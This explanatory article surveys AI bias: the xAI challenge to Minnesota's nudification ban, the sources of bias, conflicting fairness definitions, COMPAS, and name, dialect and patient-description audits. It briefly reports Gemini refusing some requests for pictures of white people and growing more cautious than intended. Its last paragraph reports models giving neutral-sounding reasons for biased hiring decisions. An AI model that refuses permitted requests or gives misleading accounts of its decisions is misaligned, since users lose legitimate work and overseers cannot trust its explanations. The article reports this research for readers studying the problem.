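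Masnick, who has no sympathy for nudify apps or for Musk, considers the ban badly drafted. In 2020 Minnesota's supreme court upheld an older state law against sharing private sexual images without consent. Masnick notes that the court relied on that law's limits. The law applied only to people who shared images intentionally and without consent, and it had seven exemptions, including ones for journalism and medical treatment. A ban based on what a tool allows, regardless of the company's intent, is much harder to defend on those grounds. Masnick thinks a law limited to AI-generated sexual images of children might have survived.

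The state replies that the harm is serious and that xAI doesn't dispute the state's interest in preventing it. In its *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction*, the attorney general's office argues that legislatures have some power to stop the tools themselves. There is also a practical case for this, since a company can change one product more easily than victims can track down thousands of pictures, and many victims never learn that the pictures exist. xAI says that it already forbids such images, has strong technical protections and is suing users who get around them.

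The courts have so far ruled only on whether the ban applies while the case continues. Federal trial judge Donovan Frank twice refused to block it. In the second ruling, on 4 September, Frank found that xAI had not shown irreparable harm and had waited almost three months after the law passed to sue, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026). By then xAI had changed Grok in the state, Ticong (2026) reports in *Minnesota’s AI ‘Nudification’ Law Already Changed Grok*. The law therefore affected the product within weeks, but nobody has published data on whether fewer Minnesotans became victims.

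On 2 October the federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit sided with xAI and put the ban on hold, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). The appeal was still under review in early November. Kosseff wrote then, in *Musk's Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI's First Amendment* (2026), that it may settle what an AI company must know or intend before a state can hold it liable. At the trial court, the US Justice Department had taken no position on blocking the law but argued that the ban goes further than federal law and that heavy state rules could slow the AI industry.

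Laws against election deepfakes have had mixed results in court as well. A court blocked California's on free-speech grounds. In February 2026, the Eighth Circuit declined to block Minnesota's because the state legislator who challenged it had waited 16 months, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026). The ruling therefore gives little guidance on whether a state may ban deceptive political fakes, or on how the same court will decide the nudification case.

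## How bias gets into a model

Bias can enter a model through its training data, the quantity it learns to predict, its design, the feedback it gets in post-training, and the way people use its output. Developers need to know which of these caused a bias, because adding training data about a group won't fix a bias that comes from predicting the wrong quantity.

### Missing and stereotyped groups

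The best-known case of missing data concerns software that guesses from a photograph whether someone is a man or a woman. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. Two standard sets of test photographs showed mostly lighter-skinned people (79.6% and 86.2%), so Buolamwini and Gebru built a more balanced set from pictures of members of parliament in three African and three European countries. No product misclassified more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. Error rates for darker-skinned women ranged from 20.8% to 34.7%, according to MIT Media Lab's *Gender Shades* page.

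An unbalanced test can hide a gap of this size. Suppose darker-skinned women make up 5% of the test pictures and a product gets 34.7% of them wrong, but only 1% of everyone else. Its overall error rate is

0.05 × 34.7% + 0.95 × 1% ≈ 2.7%

which looks like a good result.

The audit is weaker evidence about what caused the gap. The skin-tone figures describe public test sets, not the companies' own training data, and *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images* (2018) notes that the early audits did not investigate causes. The companies' later updates suggest that data mattered. By August 2018 all three had released new versions, and the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups had fallen from 20.8 to 1.5 percentage points for Microsoft, from 33.7 to 3.6 for Face++ and from 34.4 to 16.7 for IBM. IBM and Microsoft stressed the importance of training data,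 but outsiders could not tell what else had changed.

*Multiaccuracy* (2018) describes a classifier trained on CelebA, a public collection of more than 200,000 pictures of celebrities. It classified 98.4% of other CelebA pictures correctly, but on a different set of faces it misclassified 23.1% of women and 0.7% of men. CelebA has more pictures of women than of men, so a shortage of women can't explain the difference. Celebrity photographs may show too narrow a range of women.

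Later results on the same task are mixed. In *Exploring Vision Language Models for Facial Attribute Recognition* (2024), GPT-4o classified 95.9% of 10,954 faces correctly, but that overall figure could hide the same kind of gap. In *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (2025), Xiang, Andrews and colleagues collected photographs of 1,981 people from 81 countries and territories, who consented and gave their own pronouns. BLIP-2, an open model that answers questions about pictures, got the pronouns wrong five times as often for people who use "she" as for people who use "he". *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026) tested three open classifiers on AI-generated faces. Of the faces generated as "unhappy" Black women, one classifier recognised only 1% as female, though generated faces may be harder to classify than photographs. The 2018 test is hard to rerun on newer products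 because privacy law now protects many of the pictures and the Algorithmic Justice League no longer distributes them, according to its *Celebrating 5 Years of Gender Shades*.

A group can also be well represented in the data but stereotyped. Gendered Innovations, a project based at Stanford, describes training pictures in which women appeared in cooking scenes 33% more often than men. A model trained on them widened the disparity to 68%. Training a model for accuracy can exaggerate a pattern in this way. Suppose 60% of the cooks in the training pictures are women, and the model has to label a cook whose face is hidden. If it answers "woman" 60% of the time, it will be right in 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of cases. If it always answers "woman", it will be right in 60%, so the most accurate policy is to label every such cook a woman.

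### A target that carries inequality

Many American health systems use software to choose patients for programmes that give extra help to people with complex needs. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one widely used algorithm, using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically identified patients who scored above the 97th percentile for enrolment and asked doctors to consider enrolling those above the 55th.

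The algorithm did not use race, but at the 97th percentile of its scores, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic illnesses on average and white patients 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, higher blood pressure and worse kidney function than white patients with the same scores. This happened because the algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost the following year, as a proxy for how much care the patient needed. It predicted cost about equally well for both groups. At the median score, for example, care went on to cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. But among patients with the same number of illnesses, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for this gap, including difficulty getting to appointments, distrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors.

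A simplified version shows how an accurate prediction of cost becomes a biased measure of need. Let n be a patient's number of illnesses and k the spending per illness in that patient's group. Two patients, one Black (B) and one white (W), get the same score when

k_B × n_B = k_W × n_W, so n_B / n_W = k_W / k_B

If the health system spends $2,000 per illness on white patients and $1,600 on Black patients, a predicted cost of $8,000 corresponds to four illnesses for a white patient and five for a Black patient. More data or more accurate cost predictions would not close this gap.

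To estimate the effect on enrolment, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier white patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of those automatically identified rose from 17.7% to 46.5%, so 288 of every 1,000 places would have gone to Black patients instead of white patients. The simulation measures need only by counting illnesses. That count may be too low for people who see doctors less often, in which case the true gap would be larger.

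The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients with the same scores. A new target that combined predicted health with predicted cost reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

Some prediction targets are wrong for a group, and collecting more data doesn't fix them. *Fairness through Feedback* (2025) points out that commercial services that sort faces into men and women can't classify a non-binary person correctly, because neither label fits. *Towards Design Justice and Gender Perspectives* (Ferreira and Valença, 2026) reports that Google has since removed gender labels from its image-analysis service.

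### Architectural bias

Architectural bias is a tendency, built into a model's design or training method, to handle some inputs better than others. The clearest harmful case is in the tokeniser, the software that cuts text into tokens. A typical tokeniser starts with single characters or bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent pair in a sample of text. If most of the sample is English, common English words become single tokens, while words in other languages stay in fragments.

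Researchers measure the result as a premium, the number of tokens a text needs in one language divided by the number it needs in English. Câmara (2026), in *Inherited Weights*, calculated premiums for 27 articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which has official or carefully checked translations in hundreds of languages. These are the results for two of OpenAI's tokenisers:

| Language | 2023 tokeniser | 2024 tokeniser |
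|---|---|---|
| English | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Hindi | 5.41 | 1.53 |
| Tamil | 9.55 | 2.31 |
| Swahili | 1.98 | 1.42 |
| Yorùbá | 4.63 | 3.14 |
| Amharic | 9.99 | 6.76 |

Câmara founded a company that is developing its own tokeniser, but anyone can check these counts with public software. The premium depends on the text. Another audit that Câmara cites used programming lessons and found a premium of 2.37 for Yorùbá. The gaps were even wider with the older tokeniser used for GPT-2 and GPT-3, where *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) gives a premium of 19 for Shan, a language of Myanmar.

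*The African Language Tax* (2026) explains that speakers of these languages pay more for the same content, wait longer for answers and can fit less into a conversation before the model loses the beginning. At a premium of 6.76, a model with a 100,000-token limit can take in only as much Amharic as would fill about 15,000 tokens in English. This quality-of-service harm results largely from how the developer chose the vocabulary. The tokeniser of the Chinese company DeepSeek needs 16% fewer tokens for the declaration in Chinese than in English.

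Some models read raw bytes instead of using a learned vocabulary, but the disparity between languages remains. The standard encoding uses one byte for an English letter and three for an Amharic character, and Aleksandar Petrov and colleagues found in 2023 that byte-level models still needed over four times as many bytes for some languages as for others. *The Tokenizer Tax Across 25 European Languages* (2026) therefore overstates the benefit when it says that this approach eliminates the disparity in exchange for longer sequences.

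Attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on other parts of a text, can favour text because of its position. In most chatbots each token can draw only on the tokens before it, so earlier tokens can affect more of the text than later ones. Training can also teach a model to favour recent text. In 2023 Nelson Liu and colleagues tested the effect of position by moving the document that contained the answer within a long prompt. Models did best when the document was near the beginning or the end, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy fell by more than 20 percentage points when it was in the middle. This can disadvantage a group if its members tend to appear in certain positions. For example, if an employer pastes in applications in alphabetical order, the model could disadvantage people whose surnames put them in the middle, and surnames often vary with ethnicity.

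Compression makes a model smaller and cheaper by removing connections or storing its parameters less precisely. Sara Hooker and colleagues removed most of the connections from networks trained to recognise blond hair in CelebA. Overall accuracy hardly changed, but errors rose disproportionately for groups that were rare in the data. In 2024, Kelly Marchisio and colleagues found that storing language models' parameters less precisely harmed performance most in languages with non-Latin scripts. Performance in Japanese dropped by 1.7% on automatic tests but by 16% according to human judges. Compression can therefore harm groups of people, but it also makes models worse at handling rare bird species or obscure programming languages, where no group of people is worse off.

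The usual training objective has a similar effect. Training minimises the average error, or loss, over all examples. If a minority supplies a share p of them, the average is

L = (1 − p) × L_majority + p × L_minority

Suppose a minority group makes up 5% of the training data, and an adjustment would cut the majority's loss by 1 point but raise the minority's by 10. The average loss changes by −0.95 + 0.5 = −0.45, so training favours the adjustment. This matters only where the two groups need different treatment and the model can't easily learn both. If the same features work for everyone, the majority's examples help the minority too.

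### Raters' preferences and Google's overcorrection

In post-training, developers often collect people's choices between pairs of answers and train a second model to score answers accordingly. The standard formula for the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B)

where r is an answer's score and σ turns the difference into a probability. If 70% of raters prefer A, its score will be about 0.85 higher. A chatbot trained only to maximise the score would then always give A, although 30% of raters wanted B. Developers usually limit how far this training can move a model, which softens the effect.

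The choice of raters therefore matters. OpenAI relied on about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT. In 2023 Shibani Santurkar and colleagues compared how models and the public answered American opinion polls, and found that models trained on human feedback leaned towards the views of liberal, educated and well-off people. The raters may not be the only cause, since they also follow the company's instructions.

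Raters can also misjudge a dialect. *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI* (Truong, Zimmermann and Heidari, 2025) cites research by Maarten Sap and colleagues in which toxicity measures flagged speech from minority groups twice as often as other content. Sap and colleagues also found that raters were less likely to call a tweet offensive once they knew it was in African American English, so the raters' judgement was part of the problem. A developer who used such ratings to train a chatbot could teach it to avoid the dialect.

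Attempts to correct a bias can create a new one. In February 2024, users who asked Google's Gemini for a German soldier of 1943 received pictures of Black and Asian people in German uniform. Gemini also drew America's founding fathers as non-white and refused some requests for pictures of white people. On 22 February, Google paused Gemini's ability to generate images of people. Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice president at Google, explained the next day that the company had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but had not accounted for requests where a range was clearly wrong. He said the model had also become far more cautious than Google intended.

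The correction addressed a real fault, since image generators had tended to show white people unless a user asked for someone else. Showing a variety of people makes sense for a request like "a doctor", which could describe anyone, but not for one that specifies a time and place. The strange soldiers came from Google's tuning, since historical photographs are unlikely to have led a model to draw them.

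By January 2026, Google's image generation had the opposite problem. Balestri (2026), in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, used prompts such as "a person, photorealistic" to generate 1,600 pictures with each of Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5. Face-analysis software labelled 95.9% of the people in Google's pictures as white and none as Black, and labelled 96.9% of those in OpenAI's as white. The software makes mistakes, but it is unlikely to have missed large numbers of Black faces. The models differed sharply on gender, with 94% women in Google's pictures and 71% men in OpenAI's. Balestri could not see how either company had trained its model, so the results don't show whether Google had weakened its earlier correction.

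### People who defer to a model

A person who checks a model's output may correct only some of its bias. At the hospital that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, doctors saw additional information about patients before deciding whom to enrol, but they corrected little of the bias. Of the patients they enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, while choosing those with the worst predicted health would have given 26.9%. The doctors may have deferred to the score, but eligibility rules and differences between clinics also affected who enrolled.

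In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, for stealing watches. Face-recognition software had wrongly matched an old driving-licence photograph of him to a blurred image from a shop's security camera. The police then showed a set of photographs that included Williams's to a security contractor who had seen the theft only on video, and the contractor picked Williams. This did not independently confirm the match, because the software had already chosen a man who resembled the one in the video. A US government evaluation had found in 2019 that many face-recognition algorithms produced 10 to 100 times as many false matches for Black and Asian faces as for white ones.

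### Outputs that become training data

Decisions based on a model can also change the data it is later trained on. In 2016 Kristian Lum and William Isaac ran a published crime-prediction algorithm on police records of drug offences in Oakland, California. It would have sent officers mostly to neighbourhoods with many Black and low-income residents, although survey-based estimates suggested that drug use was much more evenly spread. The researchers then simulated officers recording extra offences wherever the algorithm sent them. When these records were added to the data, the algorithm's predictions concentrated even more on the same places. The simulation shows how this feedback loop could work, but not how often it has occurred in real policing.

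Generative models can create a loop when developers train new models on web pages full of older models' output. If a share p of the original material concerns some group, the chance that a sample of n generated items contains none of it is

(1 − p)ⁿ

even if the older model reproduces the original shares perfectly. With p = 0.001 and n = 1,000, the chance is 37%. A model trained only on that sample couldn't learn about the group at all, and neither could its successors. In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues confirmed that models trained repeatedly on generated data lose rare material first. Later experiments found that keeping the original data in the mix largely prevents the decline, and commercial developers have every reason to do so.

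### Is bias only a data problem?

In June 2020 a program that sharpens blurred faces turned a blurred picture of Barack Obama into the face of a white man. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, wrote on Twitter that "ML systems are biased when data is biased", and that the same program would make everyone look African if it were trained on pictures from Senegal. Timnit Gebru, who co-wrote *Gender Shades*, objected that biased datasets don't account for all the harms of machine learning.

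The claim can be tested by keeping the data the same and changing the training method, as Shiori Sagawa and colleagues did in 2020 with the hair-colour task. A network trained in the ordinary way was right about 95% of the time overall but only about 41% of the time for blond men, who made up less than 1% of the training pictures. The researchers then trained on the same pictures but minimised the loss of whichever group was doing worst, with stronger limits on memorising examples. Accuracy for blond men rose above 80%, while average accuracy fell slightly. The shortage of blond men was a fault in the data, but the training method determined how much it reduced accuracy for that group.

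Obermeyer and colleagues ran a similar comparison by training new algorithms on the same patients' records with different targets. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the target was total cost, and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The researchers describe the remedy as changing the data, because they count the target as part of it. If "data" includes targets and raters' choices as well as examples, LeCun's claim covers most of the cases here, though still not tokenisers' merging rules or the averaging of losses. But a developer can then learn little from the claim about what to fix.

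Collecting equal numbers of examples is not enough either. *Understanding Gender and Racial Disparities in Image Recognition Models* (2021) describes a Pew Research Center test in which every model learned from equal numbers of pictures of women and men but was still at least somewhat more accurate for one group. Xiang and colleagues found a possible reason in a related task, checking whether two photographs show the same person. Three models were less accurate for people who use "she", and the researchers traced the gap to the greater variety of hairstyles in that group. They suggest developers could make the model less sensitive to hairstyle instead of collecting more photographs of women.

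## How bias is measured

Researchers measure bias by comparing how a system treats different groups. For a system that sorts people, such as software that predicts who will commit a crime, they compare its decisions and its mistakes. For a language model, they usually change one detail about a person, such as a name, and see whether the answer changes. Researchers also have to decide which differences are unfair, and the most common definitions of fairness contradict one another.

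### Three definitions of fairness

Suppose a system flags people it predicts will be cases of something, such as a disease or a later arrest. Demographic parity requires it to flag the same share of each group, A and B:

P(flagged | A) = P(flagged | B)

Equal error rates require its mistakes to be equally common in both groups. The system must wrongly flag the same share of people who are not cases, and miss the same share of people who are:

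P(flagged | not a case, A) = P(flagged | not a case, B)

P(not flagged | case, A) = P(not flagged | case, B)

Equal predictive value requires a flag to mean the same thing in both groups, so that the same share of flagged people are true cases:

P(case | flagged, A) = P(case | flagged, B)

Demographic parity suits hiring and university admissions, where the law may require it, but *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) considers it hard to justify for predicting crime. The other two definitions matter to different people. A doctor reading a test result needs to know its predictive value, while a healthy patient has more reason to care about the false positive rate, which is their chance of wrongly testing positive.

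### Why the definitions conflict

Let p be a group's base rate (the share of its members who are cases), c the share of cases that the system catches, and v its predictive value. The system correctly flags a share p × c of the group. These correct flags are a share v of all its flags, so the wrong flags amount to p × c × (1 − v) / v. Dividing by the share of people who are not cases gives

false positive rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − v) / v × c

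If c and v are the same in both groups, the group with the higher base rate must have the higher false positive rate.

For example, suppose two groups of 1,000 people have base rates of 50% and 20%. In both groups, the system catches 80% of true cases, and 80% of the people it flags are true cases. In the first group, it catches 400 of the 500 cases and flags 500 people, so it wrongly flags 100 of the 500 people who are not cases (20%). In the second, it catches 160 of the 200 cases and flags 200 people, so it wrongly flags 40 of the 800 who are not cases (5%). People who are not cases are therefore four times as likely to be flagged in the first group as in the second, although the system is equally good at catching cases in both groups and its flags are equally reliable.

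Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for systems that give each person a probability instead of a yes or no. They wanted the scores to be calibrated, meaning that 30% of the people in each group with a score of 30% turn out to be cases. They also wanted cases to have the same average score in both groups, and the same for people who are not cases. Let x be the average score of people who are not cases and y the average score of people who are. Calibrated scores must average out to the base rate, so

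(1 − p) × x + p × y = p

which rearranges to

(1 − p) × x = p × (1 − y)

If two groups share the same x and y but have different base rates, the equation can hold for both only when x = 0 and y = 1, which is perfect prediction. All three conditions can nearly hold only when prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. The proof doesn't depend on how anyone arrives at the scores, so it applies to human judges too.

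Demographic parity also conflicts with equal error rates. If both groups have the same false positive rate f and the same share of cases caught c, the shares flagged differ by

(c − f) × (p_A − p_B)

This is zero only if the base rates match or c equals f, and a system with c equal to f flags cases no more often than non-cases. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* reached the same conclusion in 2026 using a different, graphical method.

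### The COMPAS dispute

The best-known example of this conflict concerns COMPAS, a program that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, and checked who was arrested again within two years. These are the results from ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, which counted a "medium" or "high" score as higher risk:

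| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Arrested again within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Rated higher risk | 59% | 35% |
| Rated higher risk, among those not arrested again | 45% | 23% |
| Rated low risk, among those arrested again | 28% | 48% |
| Arrested again, among those rated higher risk | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded in 2016 that the software was biased because, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to get a higher-risk rating. Northpointe, which made the software, rejected that conclusion in its *Response to ProPublica*. It argued that a higher-risk rating was about equally accurate for both groups, and that an unbiased test naturally produces unequal error rates when groups reoffend at different rates.

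ProPublica replied that this was true but "not the whole story". Among Black defendants, COMPAS had rated more people as higher risk than were later arrested, while among white defendants it had rated fewer. The statistician Andrew Gelman told ProPublica that the system might be unbiased from the sentencer's perspective but biased from the defendant's.

Chouldechova's formula gives a rough idea of how much of the gap in false positive rates was avoidable. Suppose that, in both groups, 61% of the defendants COMPAS labelled high risk had reoffended and it had missed 37% of reoffenders. The groups' different reoffending rates, 51% and 39%, would still have produced false positive rates of about 42% and 26%. A court could equalise these by requiring a higher score before it treated a Black defendant as high risk, but the label would then correspond to a different likelihood of reoffending in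 each group.

The gap matters because a risk rating can affect a prison sentence. Suppose a rule added a year in prison for everyone rated higher risk. Chouldechova shows that, among defendants who would not have reoffended, the average difference in sentence between Black and white defendants would be the extra year multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. Black defendants in this group would therefore serve about 11 weeks longer on average.

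*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that ProPublica's dataset contained too many reoffenders, which raised the overall rate of reoffending from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting this changes the predictive values but hardly affects the error rates, on which ProPublica based its case.

ProPublica and Northpointe both measured reoffending by arrests, which is a more serious problem. If police are quicker to arrest Black people for the same conduct, the real difference in base rates is smaller than the recorded one, and some of the software's "correct" predictions are predictions of what the police will do. Comparing error rates or predictive value can't reveal this, because both are calculated from the arrest records as if they were accurate. Demographic parity doesn't use outcomes, so it can't reveal it either.

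*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that both sides were right by their own measures. This is mathematically correct, but a court still has to choose which measure to use. If people who are flagged stay in jail, there is a strong case for prioritizing the false positive rate. If they are offered drug treatment, missing people who need help may be the worse mistake.

### Changing only a name

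A chatbot's advice usually has no recorded right answer, so researchers can't simply count errors. Instead, they borrow the correspondence study from labour economics, in which economists send employers applications that are alike except for a detail such as the name. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) cites an American experiment with more than 83,000 applications in which distinctively Black names lowered the employer contact rate by 2.1 percentage points.

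Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, adapted this design to 14 language models. They matched real job advertisements with 24,024 pairs of invented applicants, identical except for a Black-sounding or White-sounding name, and asked each model whether to call the applicant for a phone interview. GPT-3.5 Turbo, released in 2023, said yes to only the White-sounding applicant in 953 pairs and to only the Black-sounding one in 443. The gap is

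(953 − 443) / 24,024 ≈ 2.1%

or about the same as in the experiment with human employers. In the other 94% of pairs, both applicants got the same answer.

Of the 13 newer models, nine favoured Black-sounding names, by 0.4 to 3.0 percentage points, and four showed no clear gap. GPT-3.5 Turbo also favoured men by 1.9 points, while ten of the 12 newer models tested on gender favoured women, by up to 5.8 points. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2025) also found in *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* that models slightly favoured women and non-White candidates. They suspect that post-training meant to correct bias is the cause.

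Other audits have found the opposite. Wilson and Caliskan (2024) tested three embedding models in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*. These models turn each text into a list of numbers so that software can rank résumés by how close they are to a job description. According to the University of Washington, the models favoured White-associated names 85% of the time and female-associated names 11% of the time, and never favoured Black men's names over White men's. These percentages measure how often the models favoured a group, not by how much, so they can't be compared with a gap of 2 or 3 points in interview rates.

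Race and gender can also interact. VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025) describes an experiment in which Jiafu An and colleagues had five models score about 361,000 invented résumés from 0 to 100. All five gave women higher scores, and most gave Black men lower scores than White men. GPT-3.5 Turbo's penalty for Black men was only 0.3 points, but that would lower their chance of an interview by 1.4 percentage points if an employer interviewed everyone who scored at least 80. An audit that compared only Black applicants with White ones could miss the bias against Black men, because Black women scored highest.

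### Age, and rejection by every model

Most audits test for race and gender bias, but age bias may be larger. Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, asked ten open-weight models to choose between two applicants for jobs in 76 occupations. The models tended to choose Black, female and younger applicants. Every model was less likely to choose applicants over 45 than those under 35, by 1.2 to 12.7 percentage points.

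Bone and colleagues also measured how often the models rejected the same people. An applicant whom one employer unfairly rejects can usually try another, but that doesn't help if every employer's software makes the same choice. They counted an applicant as shut out if at least nine of the ten models usually preferred the rival. If each model's preference were an independent coin toss, this would happen to about 1% of applicants. It happened to 5.6% before post-training and 17.3% afterward. Most of the increase occurred because the models agreed more about qualifications, which is partly what an employer wants. But the rate was 20.1% for older applicants and 14.5% for younger ones, a difference that qualifications can't explain because the researchers had changed only the names and graduation dates.

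### Why résumé audits disagree

Differences between models explain only part of the disagreement. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which both VoxDev's article and Gao and colleagues cover, favoured women when it scored résumés and men when it answered yes or no. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* describes two earlier audits that used the same version of the model to screen résumés. One found extensive gender and racial bias, while the other found neither but did find discrimination based on pregnancy and political affiliation.

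A test can find bias for or against the same group depending on what the model is asked to decide. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), models rated women as more qualified than otherwise identical men and were up to three times as likely to hire them, but recommended paying them less, in some cases about 89 cents for each dollar offered to a man.

Keita and colleagues also found a gender gap in salary estimates. They made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for each combination of two genders and six ethnic groups, and had five older models estimate salaries as a recruiter and as a senior expert. The male versions got higher average estimates in all ten combinations of model and role, by 0.98% to 2.82%. But the men's résumés also had words like "decisive" and the women's had words like "empathetic", as real descriptions often do. When the researchers made the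 wording otherwise identical, the male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models acting as a recruiter, but in only one of four acting as a senior expert. Much of the gap therefore came from the adjectives, which a study that changed only names would have missed.

The order in which applicants are presented can affect a model's choice more than the trait being studied. When GPT-4o-mini chose between a man and a woman in *Fragile preferences*, it picked the woman 54.8% of the time and the applicant in its preferred position 92.8% of the time. If researchers always put the woman in the same position, they would mostly measure the effect of order. Bone and colleagues avoided this by running every comparison in both orders.

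Comparing two names can also miss an effect that they share. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared the same résumés with and without names. Some models gave lower scores when a gendered name was added, whether male or female, and others gave higher ones. Whether scores rose or fell also depended on the résumé.

| Audit | What the models did | Gender | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson and Caliskan | Ranked résumés by closeness to a job | Mostly favoured men | Mostly favoured White names |
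| Gao and colleagues, GPT-3.5 Turbo | Answered yes or no to an interview | Favoured men | Favoured White names |
| Gao and colleagues, newer models | Answered yes or no to an interview | Favoured women, or no clear gap | Favoured Black names, or no clear gap |
| VoxDev | Scored résumés from 0 to 100 | Favoured women | Mostly penalised Black men |
| Bone and colleagues | Chose between two applicants | Tended to favour women | Tended to favour Black names |
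| Keita and colleagues | Estimated salaries | Favoured men | Varied by model |

These results don't support a general claim that language models discriminate against women or Black applicants, or in favour of them. When asked a simple question about whom to interview, newer chatbots tend to favour both groups slightly, but this is weak evidence about the same models' salary advice or the ranking software an employer may use.

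### Changing a patient's description

In 2025 Mahmud Omar and colleagues used the same method to audit medical advice. They gave nine language models 1,000 emergency-department cases, half real and half invented. They presented each case without any personal description and then with 31 kinds of description, such as "Black", "homeless" or "high-income", leaving the symptoms unchanged. The models produced more than 1.7 million answers.

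Changing how a patient was described changed the models' advice. They more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental-health assessments for patients described as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. For some LGBTQIA+ groups, they recommended mental-health assessments six to seven times as often as doctors judged necessary. They recommended advanced scans such as CT and MRI more often for patients described as rich, and basic tests or no tests more often for those described as poor.

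Unneeded procedures carry risks, so more care isn't always better. A change in the answer also isn't enough to show bias, because a patient's description can be medically relevant. A doctor might reasonably keep a homeless patient in hospital longer because the patient has nowhere to recover, but it is harder to think of a medical reason why income should affect who needs a scan. The doctors' judgements therefore matter as a standard.

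An audit that only swaps the group named in a record can't detect that a model is less accurate for one group. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* describes a model that predicted patients' opioid risk from their medical records and was less accurate for Black patients. Researchers could discover this only by comparing predictions with what happened to real patients, because changing "Black" to "white" in a record leaves its other contents unchanged, including any gaps left by poorer care.

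### Changing the dialect

A model can respond to a person's race even when no one has stated it. In 2024 Valentin Hofmann and colleagues gave language models pairs of short texts with the same meaning, one in African American English and one in standard American English, such as "I be so happy" and "I am so happy". They asked the models to describe the speaker, suggest a job or decide a criminal case.

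In one study, language models including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs than speakers of standard English. In an imaginary trial where the text was the only evidence, the models convicted speakers of African American English 68.7% of the time and speakers of standard English 62.1% of the time. In a murder case where the sentence had to be life imprisonment or death, they chose death for 27.7% of speakers of African American English and 22.8% of speakers of standard English. These percentages don't predict real verdicts, because no court decides cases this way, but the comparison isolates the effect of dialect.

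When the researchers asked the same models about Black people directly, the newer ones used mostly positive words. Training on human feedback had reduced the open stereotypes without removing the hidden ones. An audit that states a person's race may therefore find no bias in a model that still treats people differently based on how they write.

Later work suggests the problem isn't confined to those models or to English, though there is less evidence for the newest systems. In 2025 Minh Duc Bui and colleagues tested language models on German dialects. Every model associated dialect speakers with more negative traits and was also biased in its decisions about them. Unlike Hofmann and colleagues, they found more bias when the prompt explicitly called someone a dialect speaker than when the person wrote in dialect. Developers may have trained models to be careful about race but not about regional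 speech.

### Why benchmark scores may not predict behaviour

Developers often report results from question-and-answer benchmarks, which are quicker to run than audits. One of the most widely used is BBQ, which Alicia Parrish and colleagues published in 2022. A typical question describes a grandfather and grandson trying to book a taxi by phone, then asks which of them was uncomfortable using the phone. The text doesn't say, so the right answer is that there isn't enough information. For questions like this, the bias score is

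(1 − accuracy) × (2 × share of named people who fit the stereotype − 1)

Suppose a model answers "not enough information" 98% of the time and picks the stereotyped person the remaining 2% of the time. Its score is 0.02 × 1 = 0.02, close to the perfect score of 0. The model has learned to decline the question, which is correct here. But a model that ranks job applicants can't decline to choose, and its choices may follow the stereotype just as consistently.

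Keita and colleagues review two studies in which models did well on tests of bias but showed bias in other tasks. One found negligible bias in models' benchmark answers but pronounced bias in their advice on salary negotiation. In the other, models that passed explicit tests of bias still relied on stereotypes when comparing two candidates.

Adding realistic details to an audit can also reveal bias that a simpler audit misses. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, began with résumé tests in which leading models showed little bias when told not to discriminate. They then added a real company's name, location and description of its culture, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Even with the instruction not to discriminate still in place, interview rates differed by up to 12%, always in favour of Black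 and female candidates.

Bias also appeared when the résumés had no names but mentioned membership of an alumni group at a historically Black college or a mostly white one. The models wrote neutral-sounding reasons for biased decisions, so an employer who checked a sample of these explanations would probably find nothing wrong.

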